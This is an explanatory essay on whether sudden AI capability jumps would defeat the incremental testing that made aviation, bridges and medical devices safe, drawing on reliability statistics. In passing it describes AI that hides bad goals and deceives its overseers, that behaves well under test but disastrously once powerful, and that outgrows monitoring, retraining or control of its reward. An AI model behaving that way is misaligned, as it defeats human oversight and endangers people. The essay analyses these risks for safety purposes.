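# Whether fast capability jumps in AI defeat the incremental testing that makes technology safe

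## What is the argument that a sudden jump in AI would defeat testing?

Engineers have made most technologies safe through incremental testing. They make a small change to a design, try it, fix what breaks, and only then change it again. AI companies rely on this method too. When someone finds a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safety rules (a "jailbreak"), the company can fix the flaw in the next version. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses this example to show that when progress is slow, developers can fix a fault after they discover it, because the system has not become too powerful to modify safely in the meantime.

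Some researchers think this process could fail for AI because of a jump, a gain in capability between one tested system and the next that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. The cause might be the discovery of a principle of intelligence, a supposed simple idea that would by itself make AI far more capable. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described a version of this scenario as the one that worries him most. In it, someone finds a better algorithm, runs it with the data and computing power companies already have, and gets a system far above existing AI or far above human intelligence. He compared the people who first handle such a system to people holding dynamite.

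Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People make a technology safe mainly through accumulated knowledge and cases: tests, failures and repairs.
2. That knowledge carries over only to systems similar to the ones it came from.
3. A jump produces a system unlike those that developers have tested.
4. The first serious failure of the new system may be too large for anyone to learn from it and try again.

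Therefore, incremental testing would not make AI safe after a jump, and developers would need another way to make the system safe before they ran it.

Premise 3 needs the most explanation, since any new version differs from the old one somehow. The online essay *Continuity Assumptions* lists the differences that people who expect a jump have in mind. Before the jump, AI systems reason well only about things close to their training data, and though they may have bad goals, they hide them badly. After it, they are capable in unfamiliar fields and understand their overseers well enough to deceive them undetected. A safety method that worked on every earlier system might have worked only because those systems were narrow or bad at hiding their goals.

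Premise 4 concerns whether anyone could respond after an accident. When a boiler explodes or an aircraft crashes, other people investigate and change the design. If an AI system killed most people or took control away from them, nobody would be able to do that. The "first critical try" is therefore the first occasion on which people could not recover from a failure of AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend).

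The conclusion is conditional on a jump happening. Someone could accept all four premises and still think a jump very unlikely, or think that developers could break it into smaller steps. The argument becomes a forecast of catastrophe only if both of these views are wrong. Premise 3 also rests on an unstated assumption that nobody could work out the new system's behaviour from theory. If someone could, the lack of past cases would matter much less.

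| What has to be true | What tests it |
|---|---|
| Experience is what makes technology safe (premise 1) | How does accumulated experience make a technology safe? |
| Experience carries over only to similar systems (premise 2) | How much does the test record of one version say about the next? |
| A jump produces an unfamiliar system, and theory cannot fill the gap (premise 3) | When nuclear fission was discovered, could its effects be predicted? Can developers predict what a more capable model will do? |
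| The first failure may be too large to learn from (premise 4) | Would gradual progress be enough to make testing work? |
| Jumps are likely (added claim) | Could one new idea suddenly produce much more capable AI? Has AI progress jumped so far? |
| Developers cannot avoid them (added claim) | Can the steps be kept small enough to test? |

Fission is in the table because it is the standard example of a basic discovery with enormous consequences. The question about small steps also matters in practice because Google DeepMind's safety planning assumes "approximate continuity", the idea that gradual increases in inputs will not produce large jumps in general capability.

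### How developers make a model and measure it

AI developers depend on tests more than most engineers do because of how they build their systems. A modern AI model is a neural network, an enormous set of numbers called weights that together turn an input into an output. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs improve. As a result, developers only partly understand how the model works, and they mostly have to run it to find out what it will do.

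Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a vast quantity of text and code, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point it predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every candidate. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss for that token is −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero, a probability of one half gives about 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The exponential of this loss is called perplexity, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

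A model that predicts text well needs further training to become a useful assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of checks, and the scorer might be software, a person or another model. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring but not how the model gets a high score, and its methods sometimes surprise them.

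Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, and their rule of thumb for pretraining is about six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute is an input and doesn't measure what the model can do.

Researchers use several measures of AI capability for different purposes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or programming problems. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the score can hardly rise, however much the models improve. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the AI company Anthropic has its own version (AECI). These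 indexes estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time, so two models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test.

A time horizon puts capability in terms of human work. Testers collect tasks, time skilled people on them, and find the task length at which a model succeeds at some stated rate, often 50%. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. (The model itself may need only minutes.)

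Any claim that AI "jumped" refers to one of these measures. The same new model could show a small fall in loss, a large rise on one benchmark and nothing unusual on an index.

### A large step, fast progress and a new method

In arguments about AI, "sudden" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for testing.

A jump can come from a large step between tested systems. The essay *The Problem* points out that adding ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs (the chips that do the calculation). Suppose a developer has been testing a new model each time it doubled its training compute. It then makes this tenfold increase, trains one much bigger model with the same method, and tests nothing in between, which skips more than three doublings. If capability rises by much more than it did between past releases, this is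 a jump, even though nobody discovered anything and the training may have taken as long as usual.

Acceleration is different from a sudden jump. Suppose a company improves its model by the same small amount with each version, but the interval between versions shrinks from three months to one week. Each version is still as similar to its predecessor as before, but people have less time to study the results and repair the faults. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes a much larger acceleration, in which AI that could meaningfully substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

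CeSIA distinguishes speed from continuity, which are easy to confuse. Speed is how quickly capability rises, while continuity is closer to a measure of surprise. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, another online essay, makes the same distinction. Progress from "very powerful" AI to "incredibly powerful" AI can take very little time and still count as continuous, provided that capability rises without sudden jumps.

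A sudden jump could also come from a wholly new method. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning model" trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio pointed to a visible jump on advanced benchmarks with o1 and its successor o3, and said they had broken through barriers he had expected to last many more years. On his reading, a new method and a large gain came together in that case, but a new method can also arrive without a large gain. Early guns were a new way to launch a projectile, and they fired more slowly and less accurately than existing crossbows.

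A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* offered a thought experiment in which someone invents a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and runs it. In the first 24 hours, the system goes from random weights to the level of a preschool child, and in the next 24 hours it reaches superintelligence. The commenter did not claim that this was realistic. The point was that progress is continuous throughout, yet this seems to give the developers none of the usual benefits. The reply was that somebody still has to decide to continue training after the system passes roughly human level, and could decide to stop.

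Both sides are arguing about step size, the difference in capability between two successive systems that are both tested. If the developer in the story tests nothing until the end of the second day, a single step goes from nothing to superintelligence. If the developer pauses every ten minutes to test, the same two days contain 288 steps. The algorithm is equally new in both cases. Pausing adds calendar time, and how much is worth adding depends on whether anyone could learn enough from each test to act on it.

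### From Wiener to Yudkowsky

Parts of the argument are more than sixty years old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to popular belief, a machine can produce more than its makers put into it. His example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

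Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he thought they might do so too late for their criticism to change anything. A machine works much faster than a person thinks, so people may understand how it did a task only long after it has finished. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before the driver can react to seeing it. To prevent this, people's understanding of the machine would have to develop as fast as its performance.

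He came closest to the modern argument when he discussed learning machines that might one day control the weapons in a "push-button war". He stated premise 4 when he wrote that nobody could train such a machine on experience of real war, because enough experience would probably mean that humanity was already gone. He added that by the time anyone had gathered the experience, the techniques of war would have changed too much for it to apply, which is close to premise 2. He had noticed something similar in chess, where advances in theory make earlier games less important. The machine would have to learn from war games instead, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

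Wiener, though, was concerned about the gap between a machine's speed and that of the people supervising it. His paper describes no sudden jump in capability, and the gap can open even when nobody has changed the machine.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the possibility of a jump in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion"; people now call the process recursive self-improvement. Good favoured building the first such machine and thought that human survival depended on it. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

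He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He would not guess how later machines would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This matters for testing because human designers would not even know what kind of thing they were dealing with, which is close to the most extreme form of premise 3.

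Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connected jumps to the design of safety methods in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He gave several reasons to expect a jump even if the effort behind AI grows steadily. One uses the arithmetic of nuclear reactors. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, the chain dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700 improvements. If *k* is 1.0006, there is no such limit. The two values differ by about a tenth of one percent, so a small, gradual change in the system could turn a modest gain into an enormous one. Another reason is that a promising demonstration might attract investors, whose money the developer then spends on a thousand times as much computing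 power.

Yudkowsky also explained how a system could pass its tests and then fail, using a story that he warned might be apocryphal. Army researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 100. It then classified the other 100 perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' test had not revealed this because the photographs they held back had the same pattern. Yudkowsky thought that an AI which grew more intelligent than its programmers would likewise move beyond the conditions in which it had been tested. It might behave well during development, when it could get approval only by doing its tasks as intended, and behave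 disastrously once it had the power to get that approval by other means.

Yudkowsky argued that because an AI's capability might jump, a safety method could not rely on programmers being able to monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, on superior military force, or on a reward button that a cleverer system might take from them. Any of these might work on a weak system and still fail on a strong one. He considered it indispensable that the AI not want to do harm, and he thought the techniques for building such an AI would take years to develop and had to exist before the AI did.

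He admitted that he tended to assume arbitrarily large jumps, partly because he found them probable and partly because he thought the assumption would discourage people from building AI they did not understand. He also called it the conservative assumption for managing risk. If he found a problem where slow progress was the conservative assumption instead, he wrote, he would want a plan that still worked if AI stayed near the human level for years.

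## How does accumulated experience make a technology safe?

Engineers designing a new version of a familiar machine reuse most of the major decisions from earlier versions. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical research engineer who became a historian, called this normal design. His *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) describes a designer who knows from the start how the device works and what features it usually has, and can expect a new one built along the same lines to do its job. Before the jet age, aircraft engine designers took it for granted that an engine would have pistons and burn petrol in a four-stroke cycle, with its cylinders arranged in a ring if air-cooled or in rows if liquid-cooled. The hard part was making the engine lighter, more powerful or more fuel-efficient.

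The people who built the first jet engines were doing radical design. They had never seen such a device, knew little about how to arrange its parts, and aimed for something that worked well enough to deserve more development. Vincenti did not think the line between normal and radical design was sharp, and many designs fall in between.

Incremental testing belongs mostly to normal design, and it usually runs like this:

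1. People use a design within limits that earlier use has shown to be tolerable.
2. Something fails, and investigators find out why.
3. Engineers or regulators turn the cause into a rule, such as a stronger part, a regular inspection or a new test.
4. The next designer starts from the rule, often without having heard of the accident behind it.

Henry Petroski, a civil engineering professor who wrote about design failures for decades, thought engineers learn more from failures than from successes. In *To Engineer is Human*, he argued that engineers learn from a collapse what not to do again, while from a success they learn only that they can repeat the design unchanged. Even repeating it can be dangerous, because one bridge may have stood thanks to flawless steel and good maintenance that the next bridge won't have.

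### Civil aviation and the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It cruised at up to 40,000 feet, about twice the usual height of piston airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a much larger pressure difference. Every flight pressurized the fuselage and then released the pressure. Repeated loading can grow cracks in metal, even when each load is far below what would break it outright. Engineers call this fatigue, and they had known about it since the early railways.

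On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment then put the fuselage of a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised and depressurised the cabin to imitate flights. It burst after about 3,000 pressurisations, including those from its real flights. The two lost aircraft had been through roughly 1,300 and 900 pressurisations respectively.

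De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it had survived some 18,000 cycles. But its engineers had earlier loaded the same section to about twice the working pressure to check its strength. The overload stretched the metal slightly at the most stressed points, around the windows and other openings, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers. Nobody thought this difference important, so the company found the test result reassuring.

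In Vincenti's terms, the jet engine was the radical part of the Comet, but the part that failed was the pressurised metal fuselage, a fairly normal design by then. The new engine had exposed that familiar structure to pressures for which earlier experience was a poor guide.

Regulators turned the lesson into rules and later corrected them. From 1956, American regulations let manufacturers deal with fatigue by building a "fail-safe" structure, which holds even after one part has cracked through. In 1977 an old Boeing 707 freighter lost part of its tail near Lusaka, Zambia, because a crack in a fail-safe structure had grown unnoticed. The following year, American regulators began to require manufacturers to work out how fast cracks would grow and to schedule inspections to find them in time.

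Air travel has become much safer over the decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Figures for single years are less informative. For 2025, IATA counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights, while Airbus counted three among 35.2 million in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Airbus covers only larger jets, and it left out the year's deadliest crash, Air India 171, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

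These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from studying accidents. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* credits both the new technology in each generation of aircraft and continuous small enhancements, and better engines would have helped even if nobody had investigated accidents. IATA's regional figures allow a rough check. African states completed only 19% of their accident reports as the international rules require, and African airlines have the highest accident rate. Elsewhere, there is little relation between report completion and accident rates. The states of the former Soviet bloc that IATA groups as the CIS completed 81%, but their airlines had about twelve times the accident rate of airlines in North Asia, where states completed 67%. One likely reason is that airlines everywhere fly the same few types of aircraft, so a finding in one country can lead to a repair on every aircraft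 of that type.

### Why not foresee the dangers instead?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try a technology until someone has shown that it will do no harm. He argued that the same object usually brings both benefit and danger. A vaccine protects most people and injures a few, so banning everything that might injure would also take away protection. He also thought that nobody could list the dangers in advance, and that money spent on imagined dangers would be unavailable for real ones. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover and adapt, except where people could predict a danger well and knew an effective remedy.

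Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* gives two similar examples. Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding and ulcers, so it might well fail to get approval as a new drug. If American officials in 1890 had received an accurate forecast that cars would kill more than 50,000 people a year, they would not have allowed cars.

Cars were well suited to trial and error because their victims died in separate crashes, a few at a time, and everyone else could go on changing the cars, the roads and the law. Wildavsky discussed an objection from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who held that trial and error is suitable only where errors will be small and people will notice them in time to correct them. Wildavsky favoured many small, dispersed trials, which is a good answer for any technology that people can try on a small scale.

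### Bridges that engineers extended too far

Small changes to a proven design can be unsafe, even after years of experience with it. The engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker found a pattern of such cases in 1977. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* recounts that they examined 143 accidents and picked out five episodes in which an established type of bridge failed after years of success.

| Bridge | Type | What engineers had underrated |
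|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling of the beams, and the extra load from the ties |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | The force of the wind |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of members under compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Movement that wind sets up in a light deck |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Small errors of shape, and stresses left over from welding |

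Sibly and Walker attributed the collapses to some factor that hardly mattered in the early, small examples but became decisive as bridges of that type got larger. The designers provided all the strength that the accepted method required, but the method left out the behaviour that brought the bridge down.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each new bridge is 10% longer than the last, and the designers ignore an effect that grows with the cube of the length. After ten such steps, the bridge is 2.6 times as long as the first and the ignored effect is about 17 times as large. If the effect used up 2% of the first bridge's strength, it now uses up about 35%. Nobody would notice the first step, which raised it only from 2% to 2.7%, but designers who were measuring the effect might have noticed the last step, which raised it from 26% to 35%.

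Engineers had warnings before Tacoma Narrows. Several suspension bridges had moved in the wind, and the oscillations of the Thousand Islands Bridge were potentially destructive. Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) described how engineers added cables to the moving bridges but disagreed about where to put them, because they did not fully understand the motion. Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since 1818, and by the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, was stiffening his decks with trusses and extra stays. These worked so well that later designers forgot the danger and gradually left them out, partly to make bridges look slimmer. This shows a weakness in step 4 of the cycle, because designers who inherit a rule without the reason for it can't tell when it is safe to drop.

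The bridge collapses are weaker evidence against the safety of small steps than they first appear. Tacoma Narrows was not a small step. It was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. The Tay Bridge's individual spans were all within engineers' experience at the time, and the president of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. Sibly and Walker also chose their cases because the bridges had failed. Nobody has compared these cases with a count of the bridge types that engineers extended for decades without a collapse, so they show that gradual extension can end in disaster, but not how often it does.

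The five episodes came roughly thirty years apart, which Sibly and Walker offered as a point for discussion. One generation of engineers may have been failing to pass its knowledge to the next. Petroski expected another failure around 2000 and counted two footbridges, one in Paris and one in London, that swayed alarmingly when they opened. Neither collapsed, so they support the theory only weakly. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate, but it still swayed on opening day. People walking push slightly from side to side, and once a deck starts to move they fall into step to keep their balance, which makes it move more. Dancing to a fixed beat does not reproduce that feedback.

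According to *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), new and untried forms often succeed because their designers reason from fundamentals and take little for granted. After the Tay Bridge disaster, engineers built the Forth Bridge as a cantilever, then a relatively unfamiliar type, and it was an immediate success. Others copied the design until the Quebec Bridge, with a main span almost 100 feet longer, collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers. So an unfamiliar design may be less dangerous when its designers know it is unfamiliar. An AI developer who recognised a jump in capability could also become more cautious, but would have much less theory to reason from than the builders of the Forth Bridge had.

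### Hip implants and "substantial equivalence"

American medical regulation contains something close to an official rule that small steps are safe. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company can sell many devices by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. FDA clearance means only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, and so on back to devices from before 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed those original devices for safety either.

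In 2008, without a clinical study, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that surgeons had to replace or repair about 13% of these hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the ASR hips worldwide that August. By then, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 patients had received one.

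The idea of equivalence had failed in two ways. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how many small, individually acceptable changes can add up to a device very different from the one originally tested. This "predicate creep" resembles the slow growth of the bridges. The second problem with the ASR XL was that it combined three characteristics, each of which the company compared with a different predicate, so the combination had no record even though each characteristic did. It behaved like a new device in patients, although it was only a small step on paper.

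A similar implant had given good grounds for optimism. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that the Birmingham hip, also metal on metal, needed repeat surgery in only one of 440 cases over an average of about three years. Laboratory tests did not reveal the difference between it and the metal-on-metal hips that failed. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the failed hips had worn more than the tests submitted before clearance predicted. The agency has since helped to develop harsher tests. It has also required, from 2016 on, scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company can sell a metal-on-metal total hip replacement.

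Still, most devices cleared this way do not end in disaster. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, though it thought the available data were too poor for confident conclusions. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), Dhawan, Boric and colleagues found that of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared this way between 2008 and 2023, 6.2% were later recalled, and 0.3% had a recall in the most serious class. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because someone has to notice the fault first. Even so, the figures suggest that judging a new design by its resemblance to an old one works much of the time but occasionally fails badly.

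### When a trial could be a catastrophe

The hips illustrate a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, it has become so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In 2007, three years before the worldwide recall, the Australian registry reported high failure rates for the ASR. Surgeons had implanted about 13,000 a year on average, so each year of delay probably meant thousands more patients with an implant that no software update could fix. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are cheap to correct and watching them closely enough to find mistakes early.

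Learning from mistakes still requires that people can tolerate the mistakes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied technologies too dangerous for unrestricted trial and error, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They found that American regulators and scientists had often used a more careful version, which the book calls sophisticated trial and error. People begin with precautions against the worst plausible outcome, run deliberate tests to reduce their uncertainty, and relax or tighten the precautions as they learn.

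Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. American guidelines in 1976 banned some experiments and allowed others only in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab. Researchers then tested the danger, for example by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. It turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and the authorities loosened the rules in stages.

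This strategy relies on a barrier that works before anyone understands the danger well. A biologist can build a sealed laboratory without knowing exactly which microbe will be harmful, and a nuclear engineer can put a strong building around a reactor. For an AI system that might persuade its overseers or break into other computers, developers would have to know that the barrier could hold a system more capable than any they had tested it against.

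### The conditions that experience depends on

Experience can make a technology safe when its failures are visible, survivable, understood and relevant to the next design.

Whether a fault is visible depends partly on time. An older kind of artificial hip, with a plastic-lined cup, did well in assessments at five and ten years, but the plastic broke up more often after about fifteen, according to *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. Someone also has to compare results. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, noted that the ASR hip's problem was evident after nine months once the Australian registry compared it with other hips. A surgeon who saw only a few patients would have had little chance of spotting it.

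A failure is survivable, in the sense of premise 4, if other people can respond to it, even if it is terrible for its victims, as the Comet crashes were.

The Comet also shows the danger of trying to fix a failure without knowing its cause. After the first crash the airline grounded its fleet, and engineers made dozens of modifications aimed at fire and other suspected causes. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the second aircraft broke up sixteen days later. Developers of neural networks are often in a similar position, because they can retrain a model until a bad behaviour stops appearing in their tests without knowing what caused it.

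Relevance is the condition that a capability jump most directly threatens. Aviation and nuclear engineers base their safety arguments on a stable design and a list of known ways the system can fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that developers of modern AI have neither, partly because further training or a new setting can change a model's risks. An aircraft engineer who alters a wing can usually say which old test results still apply, but an AI developer who has trained a new model generally has to rerun the tests to find out.

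## How much does the test record of one version say about the next?

A developer needs to know how much test results show about the version that was tested before using them to judge a new one. Even a perfect record shows less than people tend to expect.

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

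(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean trials the bound is 3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. The true rate could be lower, even zero, but a clean run alone can't show that it is zero.

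### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no deadlier, its developer would have to drive it about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

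That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars did sometimes kill people, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, a developer would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Common failures take far fewer miles to measure. Drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

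Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate safety before the public started using the cars. Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has driven about 275 million miles, which was Kalra and Paddock's lowest estimate of the distance needed to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths. Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and in March it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. It reached that distance by running a taxi service in five metropolitan areas, so most of this evidence came after the public had started using the cars.

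Waymo's record is very good. The company reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on similar streets. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, also studied about 50 million miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Results varied by city, and in Austin the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small.

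Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes some critics' argument that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. If so, Waymo's driving software would deserve less of the credit, though pedestrians would still benefit.

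### Failures too rare to test for

An airliner's critical systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Aviation authorities want them to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify such a requirement by running the software. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. One copy of the system would take over a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

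Testers might try to avoid the wait by measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers fix it, then projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

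*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains this slowdown. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers remove them first and are left with bugs that hardly ever appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

They also derived a simple rule for predicting future reliability from a clean record. If someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it lasts another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion clean hours.

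AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can easily copy a model. A million copies would reduce the 114 years to about 14 months. But the copies all have the same faults, so testing a million of them is useful only if they meet a million different situations, and someone or something has to judge whether each response was acceptable. Wider use also requires a lower failure rate. If a chatbot held a billion test conversations without a serious failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below three per billion. If it then held a billion conversations a day, it could still fail seriously about three times a day.

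Engineers in other fields have often dealt with this problem by not relying on a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety assessment could never assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer also had to have separate safety mechanisms. Engineers can also supplement test results with an analysis of the software's design, which is easier when the design is simple. Analyzing neural networks this way is hard because their developers understand so little of how they work.

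### Carrying a record over to a replacement

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini made this point about the RAND figures, writing that the argument holds if neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Jones (2025) quoted his message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of an email discussion on system safety.

But companies do change their cars. In October Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle was joining the fleet. If the mileage count restarted with each version, a version would have to drive for about 69 weeks at 4 million miles a week to reach 275 million. A new version usually has a lot in common with the old one, so starting from zero seems too strict. But adding all the miles together seems too generous, because a failure may come from whatever changed.

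A developer might point instead to its general record of making safe products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much weight such a record deserves. If a method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe versions in a row would leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new version is the same sort of product as the earlier ones. The calculation would need a measure of how similar two software products are, and Littlewood and Strigini said that none existed.

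They also considered whether a long series of small improvements could establish very high reliability. They thought this was good practice but not a general solution. In some large programs that had been through many repairs, each new repair was as likely to make things worse as better. There is also no limit to how much harm one bad repair can do, since it could introduce a fault far worse than the one it removed.

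Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out the mathematics of replacing an old system with one that people believe is better. They had in mind cases like a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, where the new system does the same job in the same place. American medical regulators reason in a similar way when they accept a new device as "substantially equivalent" to an old one.

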